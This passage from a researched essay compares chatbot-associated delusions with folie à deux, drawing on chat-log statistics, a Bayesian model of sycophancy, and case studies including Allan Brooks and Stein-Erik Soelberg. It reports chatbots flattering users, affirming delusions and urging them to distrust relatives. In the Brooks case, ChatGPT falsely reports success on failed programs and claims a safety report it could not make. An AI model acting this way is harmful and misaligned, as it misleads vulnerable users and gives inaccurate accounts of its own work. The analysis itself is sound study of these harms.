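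Now suppose the user changes the subject and asks for help with a spreadsheet. The user's first message has lost most of its influence on the chatbot, but the chatbot's own endorsement has not. The chance that its second reply endorses a delusion is about 21%, the same as when the user had just brought up the idea. If the first reply had been sober, the chance would be about 9%.

The table also shows when the chatbot's influence on the user overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot. The user's influence is larger on the next message and slightly larger on the second, but the chatbot's is larger on the third. The two curves cross at about 2.3 turns, in line with Mehta and colleagues' estimate of approximately two. Both influences are weak by then. An addition of 0.09 raises the odds by about a tenth, so the crossing point is less important than it sounds.

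Repeated endorsements matter more than single ones, because their effects add up when a new one arrives before the last has faded. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, its influence on its own next reply rises from 0.95 after one endorsement to 1.68 after two and 2.24 after three, and levels off at about 4. After five in a row, the next reply has about a 60% chance of containing another endorsement, even if the user has written nothing delusional in the conversation. The user's endorsements barely add up, because each has almost faded before the next arrives. If a user endorses a delusion in every message, their influence on the chatbot's next reply starts at 1.25 and never exceeds about 1.6. At that maximum, a chatbot that had not yet endorsed the delusion would have about a 28% chance of doing so in its next reply.

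The same pattern appears in the real conversations. Averaged over all the relevant messages, the chatbot's influence on itself added 1.09 to the log-odds, roughly tripling the odds. The user's influence on themselves added 0.39, the chatbot's on the user 0.38, and the user's on the chatbot 0.24, although the uncertainty ranges of those three overlap. The chatbot's influence on itself also lasted longest. Mehta and colleagues could still detect it 17 chatbot messages later, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

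### Does the chatbot influence the user at all?

Even if all of this is true of the chatbot's replies, the user's belief might have developed in the same way without them. People have long worked radio and television into their delusions, and few psychiatrists would say that the radio caused the illness. To test this possibility, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway, while still letting users influence the chatbot and each side influence itself.

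The reduced model fitted much worse. The standard measure of the difference, twice the gap between the two models' log-likelihoods, was 2,988.49. If the full model's three extra parameters had no effect, this measure would exceed about 8 only one time in twenty, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with almost 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would pass this test, so the size of the effect is more informative. An average contribution of 0.38 raises the odds that a user's message endorses a delusion by a little under half, a moderate effect roughly equal to the influence of the user's own earlier messages.

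It is harder to establish whether the effect is causal. The test relies on Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past can provide. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but an unmeasured factor can still produce it. Suppose a user hints for several messages that the neighbours are up to something, without claiming it outright. The chatbot puts the suspicion into plain words, and the user then repeats it. The chatbot's endorsement comes first in the labels, although the user may have been certain all along.

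An experiment could settle who drives the belief by having the chatbot respond differently to similar users, but as Mehta and colleagues point out, provoking long delusional episodes in people would be unethical. Replaying the same logs to different models can show how the models respond, but not how the users would have reacted to those responses.

All 19 people in the sample had been through fairly severe episodes and chose to share their logs with researchers studying harm. Users whose odd ideas faded after a chatbot agreed with them would have had little reason to volunteer. The estimates therefore apply to conversations that went wrong, and can't be used to work out how often that happens. With so few participants, the differences between them are also uncertain, although the chatbots' tendency to mirror the user seems to have varied a good deal from person to person.

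Another difficulty is that the labels describe messages rather than beliefs. Someone may still believe they are under surveillance while spending an hour on a tax return, but the model would treat that hour as time in which the influence faded. The model also resets every total to zero at the start of each conversation, so it cannot represent a belief that carries over from an earlier one. The labels agree only moderately with human judgements. The labelling model was given the three messages before each one it classified, so it may have been more likely to classify an ambiguous message as delusional when the preceding ones were. Such errors would make neighbouring messages look more alike than they are and might inflate the estimates of short-term influence.

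### What the estimates imply for origin and persistence

Mehta and colleagues conclude that people may play a strong part in starting a delusion, while the chatbot "acts as a flywheel that perpetuates the delusion over time". A flywheel keeps turning after the push has stopped, so the comparison fits the chatbot's role well. The evidence that people start the delusion is weaker. A strong immediate effect of user on chatbot shows that the chatbot follows quickly when a user endorses a delusion, but not that users were usually the first to endorse it.

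The model's baselines give the chance that a message endorses a delusion when nobody in the conversation has yet done so. For an average participant, this is about 7% for the chatbot and 5% for the user. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these figures are not evidence that chatbots start more delusions than users do, but they also don't support the idea that chatbots only repeat what users have already claimed. The labels also treat all delusional ideas alike. If a user writes about telepathy and the chatbot replies with a theory of time travel, the model records two endorsements in a row but not that the second idea is new. Finding out who introduced an idea would require tracing it back through the log to its first appearance.

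Mehta and colleagues found that the strongest pathway to persistence was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. This was partly unexpected, because most public discussion blames sycophancy. The paper divides sycophancy into the chatbot mirroring the user and then reinforcing the user's belief, and both also contributed. Developers generally value consistency, and it is good in most conversations, but in a delusional one, a single bad reply can make several more likely, and each of those may reinforce the user's belief.

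Within a single conversation, a chatbot's earlier replies may therefore help keep it supporting the belief, partly as conviction does for a human inducer. This would make the chatbot a steadier partner than its readiness to give way would suggest, at least until the user starts a new conversation with a clean context. Alternatively, a standing instruction or a stored memory may keep the chatbot in the same persona throughout. In the model, this would appear as self-influence, although the cause would lie outside the replies. In either case, the chatbot would support the belief even when the user was not actively pressing it.

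The model cannot measure authority. A user might repeat a chatbot's claim because they trust the chatbot, or because people tend to stay on the subject under discussion, and both would appear as chatbot-to-user influence.

### Why a rational user could spiral too

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot that agrees with everything can draw in someone who is neither careless nor unwell. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises their confidence by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence, given what they take its source to be.

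The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided at 50% each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views. The chance of voicing a view equals their current confidence in it, so someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
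3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates their confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The chatbot's rate of sycophancy is the share of rounds in which it behaves sycophantically. Chandra and colleagues varied this rate from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

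Each chatbot report in favour of a claim multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5. A spiral can start when an undecided user happens to voice the false view and gets a supporting report, which makes them 60% confident in it. They are then more likely to voice it again, and a second supporting report takes them to 69%. Once the reports for the false claim outnumber those for the true one by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure of it. The user's reasoning is sound except that they count the chatbot's agreement as fresh evidence, when it partly reflects what they said.

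With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and at a rate of 100%, half of all users ended up certain of the false claim. The other half became just as certain of the truth, but their reasons were equally bad. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's view. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every setting. The additional spirals with the sycophantic chatbot must come from the loop between what the user says and what the chatbot reports.

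Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies, which helped but didn't solve the problem. The first was to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. It could still mislead some users by choosing which truths to tell them. The second was to warn users, who then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was while weighing its reports. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that users learned to discount it. Some spirals still occurred when the researchers combined the two remedies, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

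The paper describes the model as an upper limit on how well people can be expected to resist. This seems right for users who have no other source of information, but that is one of the model's strongest assumptions. The simulated user never reads a newspaper or asks a doctor, and a modest amount of independent evidence would bring many of these users back towards the truth. The user's certainty also falls short of a delusion, because an ideal Bayesian who is 99% sure of something false will give it up given enough good evidence. The model can therefore explain how someone becomes convinced of a false belief, but not why the belief then resists correction.

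The model also has no dominant partner. The user begins without a view, the chatbot's only goal is to agree in each round, and the first claim the user voices is random. This makes the model closer to the echo chamber of Dohnány and colleagues than to the classic *folie à deux*. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest view, so the model also leaves out the influence of the chatbot's own earlier reports, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest pathway. Adding that pathway would probably make the spirals harder to reverse, since the chatbot would keep supporting the false claim for a while after the user had begun to doubt it.

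## Judging individual cases

A clinician can't determine what happened to one patient from averages over many chat logs. The clinician needs the patient's history and, if the patient agrees, the patient's own log. The University of California, San Francisco's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes psychiatrists there who are starting to treat such logs as evidence.

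### The history to take

The questions run roughly in the order in which things happen to a patient.

1. What did the person believe before using the chatbot? Diaries, old messages and relatives can help to date a belief. If it is older than the first conversation, the chatbot did not start it.
2. Who first stated the idea? A question can introduce an idea without claiming that it is true. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "Allyson", a 29-year-old who asked ChatGPT whether it could reach other planes of reality, as a Ouija board supposedly does. It replied that "the guardians are responding right now". She had raised the possibility, but the chatbot made the claim.
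3. What did the chatbot add? Names, proofs, enemies and tasks count for more than repetition. The clinician should also note any warnings it gave and how the person took them.
4. How many hours a day did the person use it, and for how many weeks?
5. How was the person sleeping, and did the sleeplessness or the heavy use come first? Lost sleep can bring on mania, and mania can keep someone typing all night.
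6. Which drugs were they taking, including prescribed stimulants, alcohol and cannabis, and had the amounts changed?
7. Had they or their relatives been ill before, perhaps mildly enough that nobody sought treatment?
8. Who else was in their life, what did those people think of the belief, and what did the chatbot write about them?
9. What happened when use stopped, and what else changed at the same time?

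The evidence for the five cases below varies in quality. Psychiatrists who had read the chat logs published the cases of Ms. A and the Danish student. Journalists analysed Allan Brooks's full transcript. Much of what is known about Stein-Erik Soelberg comes from videos he posted and from lawsuits. A judge set out the evidence on Jaswant Singh Chail after hearing from three psychiatrists.

### Ms. A

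"Ms. A" was a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. According to Pierre and his co-authors, she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic, but described a longstanding tendency towards magical thinking. She understood how language models work, though she had not used a chatbot before.

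She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She raised the idea herself, asking whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT at first warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". This is partly true, since a model can imitate how a dead person wrote. The delusion was mistaking an imitation for her brother, and the chatbot's later messages made that mistake easier. It told her that she was not crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". Several hours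 later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast, and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. She recovered on the third, cariprazine, and went home after seven days without delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it about a relationship. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother. This time she also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine in hospital and left after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

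She was well without the chatbot and ill again after returning to it, but this separation test can't isolate the chatbot's effect because she had also come off the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and missed sleep. ChatGPT had also switched to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and his co-authors report that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They say this supports the possibility that chatbots are more coincidental than causal in such cases. But they conclude from the log of the first episode that the chatbot clearly played "a facilitating or mediating role" in it. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

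These judgements are consistent if lack of sleep, the stimulant and grief had already put her at risk that week, and the chatbot then helped shape her illness. The case report has little on question 8. It does not mention whether she talked to anyone else during those nights, or what they thought of her search.

### The Danish student

A Danish student in his twenties became manic while using ChatGPT heavily. He had not used drugs, and neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, but he was under strain from a foot injury, illness in the family and his master's thesis. Østergaard and Klaus Munkholm, the psychiatrist who treated the man, describe the case in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026).

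At first he used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him: "It felt as though it knew me." Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", rooted in a force as old as the universe. He thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025, and wrote to several politicians about it. According to the case report, the intense use lasted eight weeks, but in a newspaper account it quotes, the delusions formed within four.

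Munkholm and Østergaard don't establish who first mentioned the Herd. ChatGPT got many of the student's own ideas from his diary, but it also supplied connections between his thoughts and events in the news. A delusion of reference is the belief that ordinary events have a special meaning for oneself, so a partner who supplies such connections is creating part of the delusion, whoever began it.

ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him. His family intervened anyway, and he agreed to go into a psychiatric ward. He kept writing to ChatGPT there, and it kept confirming that his ideas were real, much as the daughter in Geneva did on her hospital visits. The Danish staff, unlike the staff in Geneva, did not realise that the delusions were being reinforced.

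His case shows that reading the chat log can change a diagnosis. His doctors were unsure whether he had an acute psychotic disorder or mania, partly because his need for sleep had not fallen and his mood was not clearly elevated. When Munkholm read the full log months later, the grandiosity was plain, and the diagnosis was changed to a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The log came to light through the patient himself. About six months after leaving hospital, he read in a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions that the newspaper had been unable to find any Danish cases, and he contacted the journalist.

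Ward staff gave him sedatives, including one injection against his will. He left with a prescription for the antipsychotic olanzapine, which he never took. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic at discharge but had known what to say to get out. Three weeks later, outpatient staff found no delusions, and after seven months he was well and working full-time.

He therefore recovered without an antipsychotic, so it matters when he stopped using ChatGPT. If the delusions faded soon afterwards, the case would look more like the imposed type. The case report does not give the date, and even if the timing matched closely, the cause would remain uncertain because manic episodes also end on their own.

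The student is certain that without ChatGPT "it would never have happened". Munkholm and Østergaard write that they "fully agree", though they accept that nobody can know how he would have fared without it. A single case can't justify that much confidence. First manic episodes are common in people's twenties and often follow a period of stress, and many people who have one know of no relative with the illness. Even so, this is the hardest of the five cases to explain without the chatbot, because the usual alternative explanations are missing.

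### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He gave his entire ChatGPT history to reporters at *The New York Times*, and DT Next republished their investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over 21 days and some 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

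Brooks had no grand theory at first. His eight-year-old son had shown him a video about pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later called his vague idea about numbers that change over time "revolutionary" and named it "chronoarithmics". That same night Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

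ChatGPT then suggested that the theory might apply to cryptography and wrote programs to test this. When the programs made little progress, it falsely reported success. Because broken encryption would be dangerous, it told Brooks to warn the authorities and drafted his messages to the US National Security Agency and others. When hardly anyone answered, Brooks wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, and the chatbot replied that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". According to Fortune (2025), Brooks by then believed that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

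Brooks contributed the opening remark, many of the questions and the worry about being watched. ChatGPT supplied the name, the supposed proof, the danger and the duty to act. Brooks could not check the mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at it for the reporters and found that it blurred the technical meanings of terms with their everyday ones.

He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, which suggests that he kept doubting and that he trusted the chatbot to settle the doubt. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI, cites an independent analysis of one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. OpenAI's classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of reply, flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and 91% for telling the user he was unique. The rate varied between conversations, so these figures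 do not describe the whole transcript.

Brooks slept little, skipped meals and smoked more cannabis than usual as the stress grew. He had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered the cannabis significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis because he had smoked it for decades without such trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither opinion is decisive, since Vasan judged from the transcript and the therapist met Brooks after the events.

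He was not isolated when it began, and some of the people around him made things worse. His best friend, Louis, answered the first screenshot with "You might be onto something!" and was soon caught up in the story too. In the older literature's terms, Brooks had become an inducer himself. His brother suspected mania. When Brooks told ChatGPT this on 19 May, it replied, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery," and added that he did not need his brother to believe him.

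The experts' silence eventually weakened his certainty, according to Michigan Public (2026). He asked ChatGPT once more whether it had all been a hallucination, and it insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He showed this answer to ChatGPT, which stopped defending the work after a long exchange.

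When the reporters had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 continue excerpts from the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had given Brooks a sober answer because he presented the whole story at once, in a context with none of ChatGPT's earlier endorsements, and not simply because it was more sceptical than ChatGPT.

His lawyers also quote ChatGPT's confession that "it became a feedback loop, and I didn't break it when I should have". This is weak evidence of what had gone wrong, because Brooks was by then accusing the chatbot, and a model that tends to agree with its user will agree with an accusation too. In the same period, ChatGPT told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's safety team, which it had no means of doing.

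Brooks had suicidal thoughts after the belief collapsed. He went into therapy and joined a support group for people with similar experiences. His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic and addictive and failed to warn users. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on a petition to coordinate the suits over ChatGPT, lists his lawsuit as one of them.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

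Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, at the house they shared in Connecticut. He had posted several hours of videos in which he scrolled through his ChatGPT conversations. According to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, the chatbot tells him in these conversations he is not mentally ill, supports his suspicion of a conspiracy and assigns him a divine purpose.

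His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that she was watching him, that delivery drivers and police officers were agents working against him, and that he could trust only the chatbot. It also alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that she and a friend had tried to poison him. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and did not address the merits of the claims.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes two lawsuits over the deaths, which differ on where the delusions came from. The executor of Adams's estate writes that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built on it, which implies that the delusions began with Soelberg. The administrator of Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT "created and expanded on a delusional world" that he was more than ready to believe. Fox News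 reports one exchange in which Soelberg made a claim about his mother first, and the chatbot answered, "Erik, you're not crazy." That supports the executor's version, but only for that one suspicion.

He had probably been unwell for some time. The Independent reports a history of mental health struggles, and his mother's estate alleges that he was already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. The police had arrested him more than once, most recently in February 2025. His own estate claims that he spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT over several months. A clinician would still need to know how he slept, what he was taking and what he believed about his mother before he started using ChatGPT. Question 9 can't be answered, since nothing suggests that he ever stopped using it.

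The public chats are also seriously limited because Soelberg chose which ones to post. They include no discussion of killing his mother or himself, and her estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Even if the full log showed that ChatGPT kept his beliefs going, a court would have to decide separately whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over these deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because it overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. The state case is about the killing and the federal case is about the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team for the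 coordinated cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these procedural rulings decides whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told them he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Newspapers gave Sarai a lot of attention, but *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) places her late in the chronology of the case.

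Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar. He applied to the Ministry of Defence Police in March, later saying he thought the training would help. From about April he believed he was a Sith Lord, a type of villain in *Star Wars*. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. In his journal he traced the plan back to his schooldays, but he may have rewritten parts of the journal. The application and the purchase are better evidence, and they are enough to show that he had the plan before he joined Replika.

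Sarai's replies were inconsistent. When he told her he would probably die, she replied that his purpose was to live. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, she said she did not think so. She reassured him that he could act earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve she told him she would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

He had reasons to take her seriously that had little to do with the app. He had heard a female voice as a child, after being sexually abused, and since primary school he had been aware of figures he called angels. He believed that the voice and the app were the same person. In a police interview two months after his arrest, he said he had given himself up because he remembered her telling him that his purpose was to live. If so, her words, which had encouraged him, also helped to stop him. But by then he was a suspect and had a reason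 to stress his change of heart.

Custody presumably ended his access to Replika, but on 5 February, six weeks after his arrest, he reported that the three male figures had gone and only Sarai remained. She disappeared after he started antipsychotic medication. This sequence makes it more likely that she was a symptom of illness than a product of the conversations.

Dr Brown, a consultant at Broadmoor, the high-security hospital that treated Chail, diagnosed a first episode of psychosis with depression and found evidence of autism. He thought that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The BBC (2023) reports that another psychiatrist who had treated Chail was not struck by any evidence of psychosis. Chail had pleaded guilty to three offences, one under the Treason Act, and received a nine-year sentence, to begin in hospital.

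### Scoring the cases

The table scores how well the published evidence supports the claim that the chatbot played each part of the inducer's role. A score of 0 means the evidence suggests the chatbot did not play that part, 1 means the evidence that it did is weak, 2 fair and 3 strong. The scores are judgements, and those for Soelberg could change a good deal if the full log became public.

| Case | Origin | Authority | Persistence |
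|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A | 1: she raised the idea, and the chatbot made it sound feasible | 1: she steered it and pressed on past its warnings | 1: it encouraged her for a night, but the relapse came largely without its help |
| Danish student | 2: the diary was his, but the chatbot tied his thoughts to world events | 2: he felt that it knew him | 2: it confirmed the delusions even in hospital; nobody knows whether they would have faded sooner without it |
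| Allan Brooks | 3: it supplied the theory's importance, the false proof and the mission | 3: he relied on it to settle his doubts and acted on its advice | 3: it answered more than 50 requests for a reality check with reassurance |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 1: he seems to have supplied at least some of the suspicions | 2: allegedly, it became the only one he trusted | 2: his videos show it affirming his beliefs, but he was probably already ill |
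| Jaswant Singh Chail | 0: the plan and the crossbow came first | 2: he took it for an angel and sought its approval | 1: it reassured him for three weeks, but Sarai outlasted the app |

Brooks comes closest to an imposed delusion. He had no earlier psychosis, he took most of the story from ChatGPT, and he gave it up soon after hearing from a source outside the conversation. He also meets Lasègue and Falret's condition about personal interest, because he stood to gain a fortune if the theory were true, and he felt afterwards as if he had been scammed.

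The weakest part of the comparison is whether he was deluded at all. Someone who keeps asking whether he is wrong, and changes his mind when a second source contradicts his belief, may have held a mistaken belief rather than a fixed one. A secondary partner who was merely credulous would meet Lasègue and Falret's criteria, but not those of ICD-10 or DSM-IV. The Danish student certainly had delusions, but they came with a manic episode that may have run its own course, and it is unclear whether he was still writing to ChatGPT when they ended.

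## Weighing isolation, vulnerability and rival explanations

Someone who develops a delusion while using a chatbot may also have been lonely, short of sleep or already falling ill, and any of these might explain the delusion without an inducer. Psychiatrists had the same problem with human pairs, and their case reports give some idea of how often each factor was present.

### What reviews of human pairs found

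Two reviews cover most of the cases published between 1942 and 2005. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, analysed cases up to 1993, and Arnone, Patel and Tan covered the later ones. The table takes its figures for both periods from *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*.

| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Married or cohabiting couples | 18 (30%) | 22 (52%) |
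| Parent and child | 19 (31%) | 8 (19%) |
| Siblings | 18 (30%) | 11 (26%) |
| Friends | 6 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
| Socially isolated pairs | 53 (84%) | 27 (64.3%) |
| Secondaries with another illness | 48 (89%) | 12 (28.6%) |
| Secondaries with mental illness in the family | 33 (54%) | 12 (29%) |

Some of these figures are unreliable. Fifty-three of 61 pairs would be 87%, not 84%, and Silveira and Seeman's abstract gives 67.3%. The abstract is the better source, so about two pairs in three were isolated in both periods. The 89% is also doubtful, because the same table lists 54 of the 61 secondaries as having a "pure" shared delusion and 48 as also having another illness. Arnone and his co-authors report that the pairs had been associated for an average of 31 months, but that the secondaries had been exposed to the inducer's psychosis for an average of 73 months. Nobody can be exposed to a partner's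 illness for longer than they have known the partner. Since most of the pairs were spouses or siblings, the 31 may be years rather than months.

The figures for other illnesses matter because a secondary with schizophrenia might have developed delusions alone. Living with an inducer would then affect when the illness began and what the delusion was about, but not whether the person fell ill. Arnone and his co-authors favour this explanation for many secondaries. They found no significant difference between inducers and secondaries in family history or earlier psychiatric illness, but with 42 pairs and incomplete case reports, they could easily have missed a real difference.

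Some of the other illnesses support this view more strongly than others. Of the 12 secondaries with another diagnosis in the later period, six had schizophrenia and two had bipolar disorder, both of which can produce delusions without another person's influence. Three had depression and one had cognitive impairment. These conditions sometimes involve delusions, but they may also have made the secondary more dependent on the inducer or less able to check a claim. On these figures, about one secondary in five had an illness that could readily explain the delusion by itself, far below 89%.

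Neither review can show that isolation makes a delusion spread, because neither has a comparison group. When two people live in isolation and only one is deluded, nobody writes a case report about the other. *Folie à deux: short literature overview and a case report* (2026) notes that there is too little information on how often relatives who live with an inducer develop delusional ideas.

More recent reviews do little to fill that gap. Lourenço, Falcão and colleagues (2023), in *Folie a deux / induced delusional disorder*, covered 15 years of literature but did not search it systematically, so their review is adequate for describing the syndrome but not for counting how often each factor occurs. Their own patient, a 56-year-old woman, said that neighbours had begun to persecute her and her sister when their mother died. Both sisters lost their mother, so the death might have made each of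 them ill separately.

*Folie à Deux in the Setting of COVID-19 Quarantine* suggests that the pandemic may illustrate the effects of isolation. Quarantine is a useful example because the authorities imposed it, whereas most isolated pairs may have withdrawn because one of them was already ill. But the paper notes that genetic predisposition may also play an important role.

### Which factors carry over to a chatbot

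Two people who share genes or misfortunes can become ill at the same time, and doctors may mistake this for one passing a delusion to the other. This explanation cannot apply to a chatbot, which has no genes and suffers no misfortunes, so the only vulnerability to consider is the user's.

Isolation is harder to compare. An isolated human pair has lost touch with the people who would contradict them, but a chatbot user can live with other people and still go uncorrected, because nobody else reads the conversation.

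Isolation may also come before heavy use or result from it. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot for company, and Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* notes that some people use chatbots as substitutes for conversation with people. Long sessions may instead take time away from friends, or the chatbot may advise against confiding in them, as it did with the Danish student. Early psychosis can also cause both isolation and heavy use, since people who are becoming ill often withdraw and may have a lot to write about.

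Psychiatrists are still working out how to recognise dependence on a chatbot. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report on Ms. A, describes a questionnaire his group is developing to distinguish functional dependence, where someone can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot, from relational dependence, where they prefer its company to that of family or friends or feel that it understands them best. Relational dependence matters more for shared delusion, because someone who needs a chatbot to complete tasks may still have friends who would challenge a false belief.

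A chatbot's flattery may add to the dependence. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to behave considerately towards others. If so, loneliness and heavy use could each increase the other, and the question of which came first would have no single answer. To measure the effect of use on loneliness, researchers would have to record how lonely people were at the start and then randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot less.

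### What 185 reports of harm contain

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 reports and someone else's, usually a relative's or partner's, in the other 90. Many participants in the chat log study by Moore and colleagues also came through the Human Line Project, so the two samples may overlap.

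Raters with clinical experience found delusions clearly present in 102 reports. Fifty of those reports also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The true number may be higher, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about this, and many of them had probably never seen the conversations.

Isolation was one of the most common outcomes, mentioned in 105 reports (57%). It appeared in 84% of reports written by someone else, compared with 31% of those written by the affected person. Part of the gap probably arises because the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. Someone with a delusion may also see their withdrawal as a sensible precaution. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20%, which Morrin and colleagues consider consistent with the isolation. But people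 who wanted company may already have been isolated, and the reports do not measure how isolated anyone was beforehand.

The timing is only weak evidence that chatbot use usually came before the symptoms. The median length of use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four, but the two medians come from largely different people. Nearly all the figures for length of use come from people writing about themselves, while most of the figures for length of symptoms come from relatives and friends. A year of occasional use before the symptoms would also be little evidence of whether heavy use came before or after them.

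Many of the people were already vulnerable. Among those who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. The figures for all 185 reports are lower (32% and 6%) only because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about past diagnoses.

The delusions also differed from those in human pairs. Among the 102 reports, 58 described grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. In the case reports on human pairs, persecutory delusions outnumbered grandiose ones by 46 to 8 in the earlier period and 30 to 13 in the later one. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the grandiosity. This would fit Lasègue and Falret's condition about personal interest, which Pronier rejected. But grandiose delusions are also typical of mania, and a person who fears persecution may be less willing to fill in a stranger's online form.

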